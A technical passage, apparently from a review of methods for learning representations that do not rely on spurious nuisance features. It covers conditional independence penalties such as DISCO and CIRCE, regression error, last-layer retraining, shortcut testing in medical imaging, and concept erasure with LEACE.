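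Training can average out such noise over many batches if the estimate is correct on average. An estimate that also compares each example with itself is too high on average. In this batch, with h = 1, a predictor that ignored colour would have an average estimated MMD of 0.011 per label, more than the true value of 0.008 for the leaking predictor. The excess grows with the variance of R within each cell, and a constant prediction would remove it. This version of the penalty therefore also discourages useful variation.

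### One example for each label value

All of this assumes that the batch contains many examples with the same label. If the label is a quantity such as a patient's age in days, each value occurs about once, and a single pair of R and Z can't show whether the two are related. Any method must therefore assume that the relation changes smoothly with the label and use examples with nearby labels. The crudest way is to sort the labels into bins, but the label still varies within a bin, so a stable feature and the nuisance can remain correlated there because both depend on the label.

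The DISCO method of Kavak and colleagues replaces bins with weights. It penalizes the conditional distance correlation between the prediction Ŷ and the nuisance, which it computes as follows:

1. Choose a reference example i, and give every example k in the batch a weight w_k that is larger the closer its label is to y_i. The weights come from a kernel and sum to 1.
2. Compute the distances a_kl = |ŷ_k − ŷ_l| between predictions and b_kl = |z_k − z_l| between nuisance values.
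3. Centre both tables as for HSIC, but with weighted means, to get A_kl and B_kl.
4. Compute V(Ŷ, Z) = Σ w_k · w_l · A_kl · B_kl, and divide it by √(V(Ŷ, Ŷ) · V(Z, Z)).
5. Average the result over the reference examples.

The estimated quantity lies between 0 and 1. If the distances have finite averages, it is zero exactly when Ŷ ⟂ Z | Y. For a batch of n examples, a direct calculation with every example as a reference stores n³ numbers, which takes about 4 gigabytes when n is 1,000. One version of DISCO therefore uses only a random 20% of the batch as references. The other, sDISCO, uses the fact that the weighted rows of a centred table sum to zero. This reduces V to three weighted averages, which matrix multiplication can compute for all references at once with memory of order n².

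Narrowing the bandwidth of the label weights reduces false correlation but leaves fewer effective samples. Suppose that the label Y and the nuisance Z are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and that a clean prediction equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Around the average label, with a bandwidth of 0.5, a batch of 256 contains the equivalent of about 154 equally weighted neighbours, but their labels vary enough to create an ordinary correlation of 0.21 between the clean prediction and Z. A bandwidth of 0.1 reduces this correlation to 0.013 but leaves only about 36 neighbours, too few to measure a weak dependence.

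### Regressing the nuisance on the label

CIRCE, the Conditional Independence Regression Covariance, moves the difficult step out of training. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, start from a 1980 result by J. J. Daudin: R ⟂ Z | Y holds exactly when

E[g(R) · (f(Z, Y) − E[f(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and f with finite variance. The bracket is what remains of f after subtracting its average for each label. Only the nuisance side needs this subtraction. Since Z and Y don't change while the encoder learns, one regression before training is enough.

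To cover many functions at once, CIRCE uses the features ψ(z) behind a kernel, which are a possibly infinite list of functions of z whose inner product is ⟨ψ(z), ψ(z′)⟩ = k(z, z′). The steps are:

1. On M held-out pairs of label and nuisance, regress ψ(z) on y with kernel ridge regression, a smooth non-linear regression. Call the fitted average μ̂(y).
2. For each example in a batch of size B, compute the residual e_i = ψ(z_i) − μ̂(y_i).
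3. Compute the penalty

   Σ k(r_i, r_j) · k(y_i, y_j) · ⟨e_i, e_j⟩ / (B(B − 1)),

   with the sum over all pairs i and j.

After the first step, a batch requires only comparisons among its own examples and with the held-out set. The sum includes each example's comparison with itself, which adds an error of order 1/B. With a Gaussian kernel on R, however, these terms don't depend on R, so they don't affect training.

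With Gaussian kernels and a perfect regression, the population value of CIRCE is zero exactly when R ⟂ Z | Y. The estimate has an error of order 1/√B from a batch of size B and, at best, 1/M^(1/4) from a regression fitted on M held-out pairs. At that rate, halving the regression error takes 16 times as many held-out pairs.

Other kernel measures also require regressing R on Y. The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) compares, at each label value, the joint distribution of R and Z with the product of their separate distributions. It needs three regressions, and the two that involve R must be repeated for every batch. The kernel-based conditional independence statistic (KCI) regresses both R and Z on Y and measures whether their residuals are related. Researchers use KCI mainly to test for conditional independence.

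### What regression error does to the penalty

A linear version of CIRCE shows the effect of a wrong regression. In the earlier Gaussian example, R = Y + εZ + noise, with a correlation of 0.8 between Y and Z and a noise variance of 1. The penalty is the squared covariance between R and the residual Z − âY, where â is the estimated slope. When â equals the true slope of 0.8, the penalty is zero only at ε = 0.

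Now suppose that the regression gives â = 0.85, a typical error with about 144 held-out pairs. The covariance becomes

−0.05 · (1 + 0.8ε) + 0.36ε,

which is zero at ε = 0.156. The clean representation has a positive penalty and the leaking one has none, so raising λ drives the model towards the leak. When the correlation flips to −0.8, the mean squared error is 0.569, compared with 0.5 for the clean representation. If the regression had instead given 0.75, the penalty would be zero at ε = −0.125, and the model would use the nuisance in reverse.

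Regressing R on Y as well would make the false covariance the product of two errors. If both slopes were off by 0.05, the penalty would be zero at an ε with a magnitude of about 0.007. This is the advantage of KCI over CIRCE, but during training the extra regression has to be estimated from a single batch.

Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, derive the general result that an imperfect regression gives CIRCE a false nonzero value, even when R ⟂ Z | Y holds and the sample is unlimited. This value depends on how R varies with the label. In KCI, the false value depends on the errors of both regressions. These errors usually change smoothly with the label, so examples with similar labels have errors in the same direction, and their products add up instead of cancelling. One remedy is to fit two regressions of R on separate halves of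 the data and multiply the residuals of one by those of the other. Each regression is less accurate, but their errors no longer reinforce each other.

### An impossibility theorem and the thirtieth decimal place

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence can work for every continuous distribution. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which R ⟂ Z | Y holds, it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size, which is no better than raising an alarm at random.

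*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with an example. Draw Y from a normal distribution and let D be its thirtieth decimal digit. Let R and Z each equal D plus independent noise of variance 1. R and Z have a correlation of about 0.89, and Y seems unrelated to either. Yet Y determines D, and once D is known only the independent noises remain, so R ⟂ Z | Y holds exactly. Whoever runs a test would have to know which decimal place to examine. Shah and Peters show that for every real conditional dependence and any given test, there is a conditionally independent distribution of this kind that the test can't distinguish from it.

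The theorem doesn't apply to labels with a few discrete values, for which valid and powerful tests exist. It also doesn't explain most failures in practice, because few real quantities depend on the thirtieth decimal place of another. He et al. trace those failures to the regression, which estimates the average kernel features given the label, called conditional mean embeddings. They prove that if the true embeddings were known, a simple test based on KCI would keep its false-alarm rate at any sample size and detect every dependence with enough data. The test is very cautious. With Gaussian kernels, 10,000 examples and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect dependence only if KCI exceeded 0.55. But its existence shows that the impossibility comes entirely from having to estimate the embeddings.

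Knowing the nuisance's distribution given the label is enough for CIRCE. Designers who assign the nuisance themselves, for example by pasting backgrounds behind objects at random with known probabilities, can therefore avoid the regression problem.

### The kernel on the label

KCI and CIRCE also contain a kernel on the label, which determines how far apart two labels can be and still be treated as similar. He et al. test its effect with data in which R and Z are each a function of Y plus noise, and the correlation between the two noises is sin(βY). This correlation is positive for some labels and negative for others, and averages to zero. The generalized covariance measure (GCM), a test by Shah and Peters, can't detect it because it uses only the average covariance of the residuals.

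With β = 1 and noise of variance 1, He and colleagues' formula gives a KCI of 0.022 for a label bandwidth of 0.1, a KCI of 0.101 for a bandwidth of 1, and a KCI of 0.004 for a bandwidth of 10. A large bandwidth mixes labels whose correlations cancel, and a small one leaves too few pairs. The best bandwidth depends on how fast the dependence changes with the label, which can differ from how fast the averages of R and Z change. CIRCE nevertheless reuses the kernel that worked best for the regression, and a penalty built this way could give almost no weight to leakage that alternates in sign as the label changes.

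Choosing the bandwidth that makes a test most sensitive creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. He et al. fitted the regressions on 200 or 1,000 examples and ran the test on 200 others, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With 1,000 examples, the rate stayed under control at every bandwidth. With 200, it rose sharply over a range of bandwidths, and maximizing sensitivity tended to select a bandwidth in that range because the regression errors there looked like a strong signal. In a second experiment with several label variables, the false-alarm rate reached 21% when the averages and the dependence involved the same variable, and 10% when they involved different ones. Adding test data without improving the regression doesn't help. The regression errors still add the same spurious amount to the test statistic, while the alarm threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number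 of test examples, so a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

Unlike a test, a penalty has no threshold, and training responds only to how its value changes with the representation R. An error that is the same for every R would therefore invalidate a test but not affect training. Errors that vary with R can push the model away from useful features or, as in the example with â = 0.85, towards the nuisance.

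A measure can be a poor test of conditional independence and still be a usable penalty. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues drew labels from a circle of radius 1 and made R and Z noisy copies of them, with noise of about 0.07 in each coordinate. In the dependent version, R and Z shared the noise in one coordinate. As the regression data increased, CIRCE missed this dependence in about 90% of trials, while KCI almost never did. CIRCE doesn't subtract the label's own influence on R, which was much larger than the shared noise. CIRCE can still help in training, probably because the penalty's effect adds up over thousands of batches, whereas a test has to decide from one sample.

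### The CIRCE experiments

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues first compared CIRCE with HSCIC and GCM on simulated data with 8,000 training examples. In two cases with scalar variables, all three penalties made the predictions almost perfectly insensitive to the nuisance, but the mean squared error on data like the training set rose from 0.0002 to about 0.197 in one case and from 0.027 to about 1.17 in the other. The data had been scaled to variance 1. If this included the target, always predicting the mean would have given an error of about 1, so the models in the second case may have learned to predict a constant.

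Differences between the methods appeared when the variables had more dimensions. With a nuisance of up to 20 dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC offered similar trade-offs between error and invariance, while GCM lost more accuracy. With a label of 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely. This might be expected, since it must repeat difficult regressions in every batch.

Their image experiments used pictures of simple shapes, with the shape's vertical position as the label and a nuisance connected to its horizontal position. They shifted each picture vertically at random, which made the horizontal position the more precise clue to the label in training, and then tested on pictures in which the horizontal and vertical positions were unrelated. They ran each penalty with ten random starts over a range of λ. When the nuisance was a linear function of the label plus noise, CIRCE with a large λ matched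 GCM and did better than HSCIC.

In a second version, the horizontal position was the label plus a small multiple of Z², where Z was symmetric noise. Z itself is then uncorrelated with the horizontal position, so GCM has nothing to penalize even when the model relies entirely on the shortcut. CIRCE did best, followed by HSCIC. GCM improved slightly as λ rose but became numerically unstable when λ was large. On photographs of faces, with camera angle as the label and light direction as the nuisance, CIRCE was slightly better than HSCIC when each used its best λ.

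### The DISCO experiments

Kavak and colleagues compared more methods on six tasks, using test sets without the training association. The first two columns give R², the share of the label's variance that the model explains, for the shapes and blobs tasks, where the label is continuous. The next three give accuracy averaged over the classes for predicting head pose with lighting as the nuisance, sex with skin tone as the nuisance, and type of bird with background as the nuisance. The last column gives worst-group accuracy for predicting whether one sentence follows from another, where negation words are the shortcut.

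| Method | Shapes | Blobs | Pose | Sex | Birds | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.417 | 0.281 | 60.7% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.467 | 0.647 | 69.2% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 35.6% |
| MMD within labels | – | – | – | 82.4% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 70.8% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 68.1% | 82.2% | 89.4% | 51.6% |
| DISCO, 20% of references | 0.688 | 0.759 | 80.4% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
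| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 77.0% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 76.0% |
| No penalty, unbiased training data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 97.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% | – |

No penalty matched training on unbiased data. The better DISCO version recovered about 80% of the lost performance on shapes and blobs but only 53% on pose. CIRCE recovered 92% on birds, and Kavak and colleagues think this may be because they gave it a larger search over settings. A method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, without measuring dependence, came within about two points of the best DISCO version on sex, birds and sentences.

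The researchers chose each method's settings, including λ, on validation data that was also free of the association, except perhaps on the sentence task, which followed a different protocol. A designer who has only biased data can't choose λ this way, so the table probably overstates how well all the methods would work for that designer.

Kavak and colleagues also report that their first version of sDISCO contained a mathematical error. The faulty penalty scored 0.619 on shapes and 69.4% on pose, well below the corrected version, but its score of 0.788 on blobs was higher than the corrected version's. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that a penalty measures what it is supposed to measure.

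### When only some cases have a nuisance label

Hospital records, surveys and image collections often include the nuisance for only some cases. It is easy to train the predictor on all cases and compute the penalty only on those with a recorded nuisance, but this enforces R ⟂ Z | Y, Δ = 1 instead of R ⟂ Z | Y, where Δ = 1 marks a recorded case. Goldstein and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other.

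In one of their examples, Z is a fair coin, 0 or 1, and R is 1 when Y ≥ Z and 0 otherwise. For labels between 0 and 1, R reveals Z completely. If the dataset records the nuisance only when R = 1, then R is constant among the recorded cases and the penalty is zero. The penalty can also wrongly reject a clean R. If the dataset records Z only when R or Z is negative, then every recorded case with a positive Z has a negative R, which makes R appear to depend on Z.

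They correct for the missing values with two auxiliary models. G is the probability that a case has a recorded nuisance, given its input and label, and m is the expected value of Z given the same information. For the average of Z, the two combine as

E[Z] = E[ΔZ/G − ((Δ − G)/G) · m].

The first term gives more weight to recorded cases of kinds that are rarely recorded. The second uses predictions of Z to correct what remains. The formula is "doubly robust", meaning it is right if either G or m is right. The MMD involves pairs of cases, so its version replaces G with the product of the two cases' probabilities. Simpler versions use only G or only m. All these versions assume that whether a case is recorded doesn't depend on Z, given the input and label. The versions that use G also need every kind of case to have some chance of being recorded.

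The table gives test accuracy at λ = 1, averaged over three runs.

| Task | No penalty | Recorded cases only | All nuisance values known | Doubly robust | Using only m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 67% | 77% | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Textured digits | 13% | 63% | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| Hospital stays | 64% | 64% | 66% | 62% | 66% |

The digits task resembles the two-colour task, with two background textures as the nuisance and a quarter of the labels flipped. The dataset included the texture for every dark image with label 1 and for 20% of the other images. Penalizing only the images with recorded textures reduced the MMD measured on all the training data from 2.05 to 0.02, but accuracy was still 11 points below that of the model trained with every texture known. The standard deviation across runs was 17 points. A larger λ didn't close the gap, as the two accuracies were 65% and 75%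 at λ = 5.

In the hospital task, the model predicts whether a stay in intensive care will last longer than two and a half days, and the nuisance is whether the record lists the patient as white. Even with every nuisance value known, the penalty raised accuracy by only two points. The doubly robust version did worse than no penalty, which Goldstein and colleagues attribute to a noisy estimate during training. They recommend trying all three corrections and choosing among them on validation data.

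These corrections need at least some recorded values of each nuisance. Kavak and colleagues tested the case of an unrecorded nuisance, using pictures of shapes whose horizontal and vertical positions were both shortcuts for predicting their size. Penalizing dependence on only the horizontal position made the predictions much less sensitive to both coordinates, but some sensitivity to each remained.

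## Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that a representation R still contains information about the nuisance Z, even if the final predictor doesn't use it. This leakage is a property of the representation and the data. Reliance is how much predictions change with Z, so it also depends on how the predictor maps R to Ŷ. An independence penalty acts on leakage, but accuracy under reversal depends on reliance.

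### From recoverability to reliance

The usual inference from a successful probe has four steps:

1. A probe predicts Z better from R and the label together than from the label alone.
2. R therefore contains information about Z beyond what the label gives.
3. The predictor computes Ŷ from R, so Ŷ depends on that information.
4. Accuracy will therefore fall when the association between Z and the label reverses.

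If the probe succeeds on new data, R does leak, but Ŷ may not depend on the leaked information, because a function of R can ignore part of R. Suppose that in the two-colour digit task R contains shape and colour, and the final predictor gives colour a weight of zero. A probe then recovers colour perfectly and the leakage is at its maximum of 0.469 bits, but accuracy is 75% whatever the association between colour and label.

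Even if Ŷ depends on Z given the label, the predictor may not be using a shortcut. For example, a disease might be harder to see on X-rays of older patients. A model that used only signs of the disease would then miss more cases among them, so its predictions would vary with age among patients with the disease.

Conversely, a probe's failure to recover nuisance information rules out reliance on it only when the leakage is exactly zero. Suppose R is just the prediction, and the predictor follows colour on a random 60% of images and shape on the rest. A probe given this prediction and the label identifies the colour with 90% accuracy, the same as a probe given only the label. The prediction doesn't improve accuracy because the label's usual colour is more likely even when the prediction is wrong, at 56%. Yet the predictor's own accuracy falls from 84% in training to 36% when the correlation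 between colour and label is reversed. The leakage is about a quarter of the maximum and would show up in the probe's log loss, though not in its accuracy.

Researchers can also test reliance directly. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by selecting cases where a surface cue is present but the true label differs from the cue's usual label. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often in these cases than when the cue is absent, it probably relies on the cue. In the digit task, the same test would compare how often the model labels green 0s and red 0s as 1.

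### Retraining only the final layer

Changing the predictor while keeping R fixed gives the clearest evidence that reliance can change while leakage stays the same. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, froze the encoder and discarded the final layer. They fitted a new final layer on a small held-out dataset in which every combination of label and nuisance was equally common. R is the same function of the input before and after this retraining, so its leakage on any given data is also the same.

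The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and nuisance. Group DRO, the comparison method, trains the whole network to minimize the loss on the worst group and requires the nuisance value for every training example.

| Task | Nuisance | Ordinary training | Final layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
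| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On the bird images, the ordinary model's errors on unusual backgrounds show that R contained information about the background. Retraining the final layer left that information in R, but the new layer used it much less. R also contained the stable feature before retraining. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, which had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, reached 94% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

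Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same retraining to networks trained with group DRO. On the birds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 90.6% for group DRO and 68.8% for ordinary training. After retraining, it was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Across all their datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. So a method can do well under reversal mainly by weighting the same features better, and its score doesn't show that it removed the nuisance from R.

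Retraining can help somewhat even when the held-out data aren't fully balanced, which had puzzled researchers. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Some methods improve the balance implicitly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong. The experiments didn't support the researchers' initial suspicion that the geometry of the features explained why retraining helped.

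Balanced data don't always remove reliance on the nuisance. In the earlier Gaussian family, the best predictor on nuisance-randomized data still used it. The encoder may also have learned the stable feature poorly. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows for a simplified model that ordinary training guarantees good enough features only if the stable feature is less noisy than the spurious one. Using object photographs, Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the final layer on images without their original texture raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to only 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

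Whether nuisance information affects predictions also depends on the form of the final predictor. *SpurAudio* (2026) studies sound recognition from a few examples and finds that background noise mostly affects the length of the representation vector, while the target sound affects its direction. When the background changed, classifiers that compare vectors by dot product, which depends on length, lost more accuracy than classifiers that compare only angles.

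Leaked information can even be useful if the predictor adapts to each new dataset. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using a stable predictor's outputs as provisional labels. In the digit task under reversal, colour agrees with the shape-based label in 30% of images. Since shape is right 75% of the time, the true agreement a must satisfy

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.3,

so a is 10%. The model can then use colour in reverse and reach 90% accuracy without any labels from the new dataset. This calculation requires shape and colour to be independent given the label, and it is impossible if a penalty has removed colour from R.

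### Debiased language models that encode more of the shortcut

In language understanding, some training methods reduce a model's reliance on nuisance information while making that information easier to recover. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The debiasing methods train a weak model to capture such shortcuts, then use its predictions to focus the main model's training on harder examples.

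Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect the shortcut in each model's representation R. They scored the probes by compression, which is how many times shorter a description of the probe's target labels becomes with the help of R. Higher compression means that the shortcut is easier to extract. For the shortcut in which the second sentence is a contiguous part of the first, ordinary training gave a compression of 3.2 and an accuracy of only 6.5% on cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The best debiasing method raised accuracy on those cases to 57.6%, but it also raised compression to 4.7.

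Compression and robustness correlated positively in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the coefficient was −0.26. Each coefficient comes from only six to eight models, so the values are uncertain. Strengthening one debiasing method step by step also made the shortcut easier to extract. Probing within a single label didn't change the trends, so information about the label doesn't seem to explain them.

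None of these methods penalizes information in R, so the results don't show that independence penalties raise extractability. A model might need to detect overlapping words to discount them, though the experiments didn't test this. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same rise in extractability for the earlier methods it tested, but its own method, which acts on the features, lowered extractability.

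### Dependence and accuracy in the RepLIn experiments

Other experiments do find that models with more dependence tend to lose more accuracy. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses a task built from points arranged like a windmill. The label determines which blade a point lies on, and the nuisance determines its distance from the centre. The blades twist, so the label is harder to learn than the nuisance. The label and the nuisance were identical in 99% of the 40,000 training points and unrelated in the other 400.

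The network learned one representation for the label and another for the nuisance. Sreekumar and Boddeti measured the dependence between the two representations on data where the label and nuisance were unrelated, using a normalized version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

| Training | Accuracy with the association | Accuracy without it | Normalized dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 58.56% | 0.786 |
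| Resampled | 93.24% | 68.65% | 0.537 |

Resampling showed the network the 400 unusual points as often as the rest, which reduced both the dependence and the loss of accuracy. Without the association, ordinary training did slightly worse than always guessing the more common label, which makes up 60% of cases.

They then trained many resampled networks, varying their depth, width and training time. The rank correlation between dependence and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81, or 0.75 with another measure of dependence. Every network with a large drop had high dependence, but some with high dependence had little or no drop. We would expect this if reliance requires leakage but leakage doesn't always lead to reliance.

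A correlation across models doesn't show that leakage caused the drop. Depth, width and training time could each affect both the leakage and the drop. For example, a network that hasn't yet learned the twisted blades would have a representation dominated by distance, and would also be inaccurate once distance stopped predicting the label.

Deliberately changing the dependence gives stronger evidence. The RepLIn method penalizes dependence between the two representations on the unusual points. With resampling and 1% unusual points, it raised accuracy on data without the association from 70.2% to 78.4%. With 5%, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 86.4%. But RepLIn also rewards each representation for depending on its own target, so the independence penalty may not account for all of the improvement. In a larger task with five related variables, RepLIn helped a lot when half the data were unusual,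 but generally not when 10% or less were.

The measure of dependence can also miss complete reliance on the nuisance. If the label's representation contained only the nuisance, and the nuisance's representation only the label, the two representations would still be independent on the unusual data. Sreekumar and Boddeti show for a linear model that prediction loss rules out this swap when there are enough unusual examples.

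They also compared the distributions of R for the two nuisance values within each label, which is closer to measuring conditional leakage. The next table shows the divergence between these distributions, which is zero if R ⟂ Z | Y. Half of the training points in these runs were unusual.

| Method | Divergence | Accuracy without the association | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.475 | 76.9% | 18% |
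| Invariant risk minimization | 0.369 | 78.2% | 16% |
| Group DRO | 0.398 | 80.1% | 2% |
| RepLIn | 0.166 | 87.9% | 8% |

RepLIn had the least leakage and the highest accuracy. Group DRO leaked slightly more than invariant risk minimization, yet its accuracy barely dropped, partly because it was already lower, at about 82%, when the association held.

### Varying how strongly a medical model encodes age

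Shortcut testing, a method from medical imaging, changes how strongly a model encodes the nuisance and then checks whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, applied it to a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's age as the nuisance:

1. Train the encoder with two final predictors, one for the condition and one for age. Scale the age predictor's gradients up to make R encode age more strongly, or reverse them to make R encode it less.
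2. Freeze each encoder, fit a fresh linear predictor of age, and record its average error in years.
3. Measure how the model's error rates vary with age, separately for patients with and without the condition.
4. Across 125 models, check whether stronger encoding of age goes with larger differences in error rates.

On the original data, an unmodified model encoded age only weakly. The linear predictor was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. Still, the rank correlation between encoding and unequal error rates was 0.22, enough for Brown and colleagues to conclude that the model used age as a shortcut. When they removed cases to strengthen the association between age and the condition, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from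 zero.

The strength of encoding predicted unfairness poorly across datasets. Among models whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data. In the biased data, weakening the encoding roughly halved the unfairness and reduced performance only slightly.

A skin-condition model gave a different result. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade. But changing the age encoding had no statistically significant effect on this difference. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, however, because the correlation was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that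 counted as a shortcut on the X-rays.

Because the researchers set the encoding themselves, these correlations are stronger evidence of causation than those between networks of different sizes. Scaling the age gradients might still affect other features in R, and the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure the harm it does.

### Why training takes up a leaked signal

A leaked signal that improves predictions is useful to a predictor, but ordinary training can also favour a shortcut that doesn't improve them, as it did in Puli's linear model. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the bias towards large margins causes this when the loss is cross-entropy, also called log loss. The margin of an example is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output.

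In their linear task, the input is

x = [B·z, y, δ],

where z agrees with y in 90% of training cases and δ is a list of random numbers unrelated to either. The second coordinate is the stable feature, which equals the label. The experiment used B = 10, 298 random numbers and 1,000 examples.

When some linear model can fit all the labels, gradient descent on the cross-entropy moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Using only the stable coordinate takes a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin and adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. The model can fit the examples that contradict the shortcut by memorizing their random numbers. If only one of the 1,000 examples contradicts it, a solution that combines the shortcut with memorization has a sum of squares of about 0.04,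 compared with 1 for the stable coordinate.

Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, but Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut still has more influence than the stable coordinate when fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict it, provided there are enough random numbers and B is large enough. The model is then right on at most half of new cases that contradict the shortcut. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a related effect during training. Once the shortcut fits most examples, the loss on those examples flattens out, and little gradient remains for learning the stable features.

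The scale B affects reliance but not leakage, so two representations with the same leakage can lead to very different reliance. For example, multiplying a coordinate of R by 10 leaves its information about Z unchanged, but a tenth of the weight on that coordinate then has the same effect on the prediction.

Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once the margin passes a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the linear task with fewer coordinates than examples, a model with equal margins can use only the stable coordinate. On image and text tasks, these losses matched or beat two-stage methods that need more computation, and training with them required no record of the nuisance.

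Regularization has a similar effect in regression. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. As a small example, let the label equal a stable feature S, and let Z have a correlation of 0.8 with S, both with variance 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression minimizes

E[(Y − aS − bZ)²] + τ(a² + b²).

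Without the ridge term, a is 1 and b is 0. At τ = 0.1, a is 0.81 and b is 0.14, because splitting the weight between two correlated inputs lowers the sum of squared weights. If Z were scaled to a tenth of its size, its contribution to the output would fall by a factor of about 20, but its leakage would stay the same.

Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on spurious features by replacing the stable part of an input with that of an unrelated example and checking whether the output still correlates with the original label. As the ridge penalty increases from zero, reliance rises, then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink all outputs. With enough data, the penalty that minimizes loss on the training distribution lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A designer who tunes the penalty on validation data from that distribution will therefore tend to accept some reliance.

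The analysis also clarifies the idea that models tend to rely on simple shortcuts by defining a nuisance as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, like a uniform blue background behind a boat. In photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the background's variation more evenly over all directions reduced the model's reliance on the background. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like ridge regression even when the ridge term is zero. This may help explain why large networks pick up shortcuts even without explicit regularization.

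Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models that fit the training data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose a stable feature and two nuisances all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. Each feature gets a weight of 2/3. If the designer removes one nuisance, the weights on the other nuisance and the stable feature both rise to 1. They found a similar effect in a network that predicted from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a shortcut made the network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

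## Erasing the nuisance after training

An independence penalty can only affect an encoder during training. Often the designer has only a trained encoder's output, such as the image vectors of a published model. Concept erasure edits these vectors with a fixed formula. The simplest erasers target a condition much weaker than independence, but they meet it exactly on the data used to fit them, so a little algebra is enough to work out what dependence on the nuisance can remain.

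### Linear guardedness and LEACE

A representation R linearly guards the nuisance Z if no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as log loss. For a nuisance with values 0 and 1, this holds exactly when the two groups have the same average representation. Writing p for the share of cases with Z = 1,

Cov(R, Z) = p(1 − p) · (E[R | Z = 1] − E[R | Z = 0]),

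so equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition.

Equal averages are enough because any linear score a·R + b then has the same average, m, in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, so always outputting m does at least as well as the linear score. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant score lowers the log loss.

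LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", reaches this condition while changing R as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023). For a binary nuisance the steps are:

1. Estimate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of R, and the vector c = Cov(R, Z).
2. Compute the least-squares linear prediction of the nuisance, Ẑ = E[Z] + c·Σ⁻¹(R − μ).
3. Subtract the part of R that moves with this prediction:

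   R′ = R − c · (Ẑ − E[Z]) / Var(Ẑ).

A least-squares prediction satisfies Cov(Ẑ, Z) = Var(Ẑ), so Cov(R′, Z) = c − c = 0. If the designer knows the nuisance value of every case, a variant called Oracle LEACE uses Z instead of Ẑ and changes R even less.

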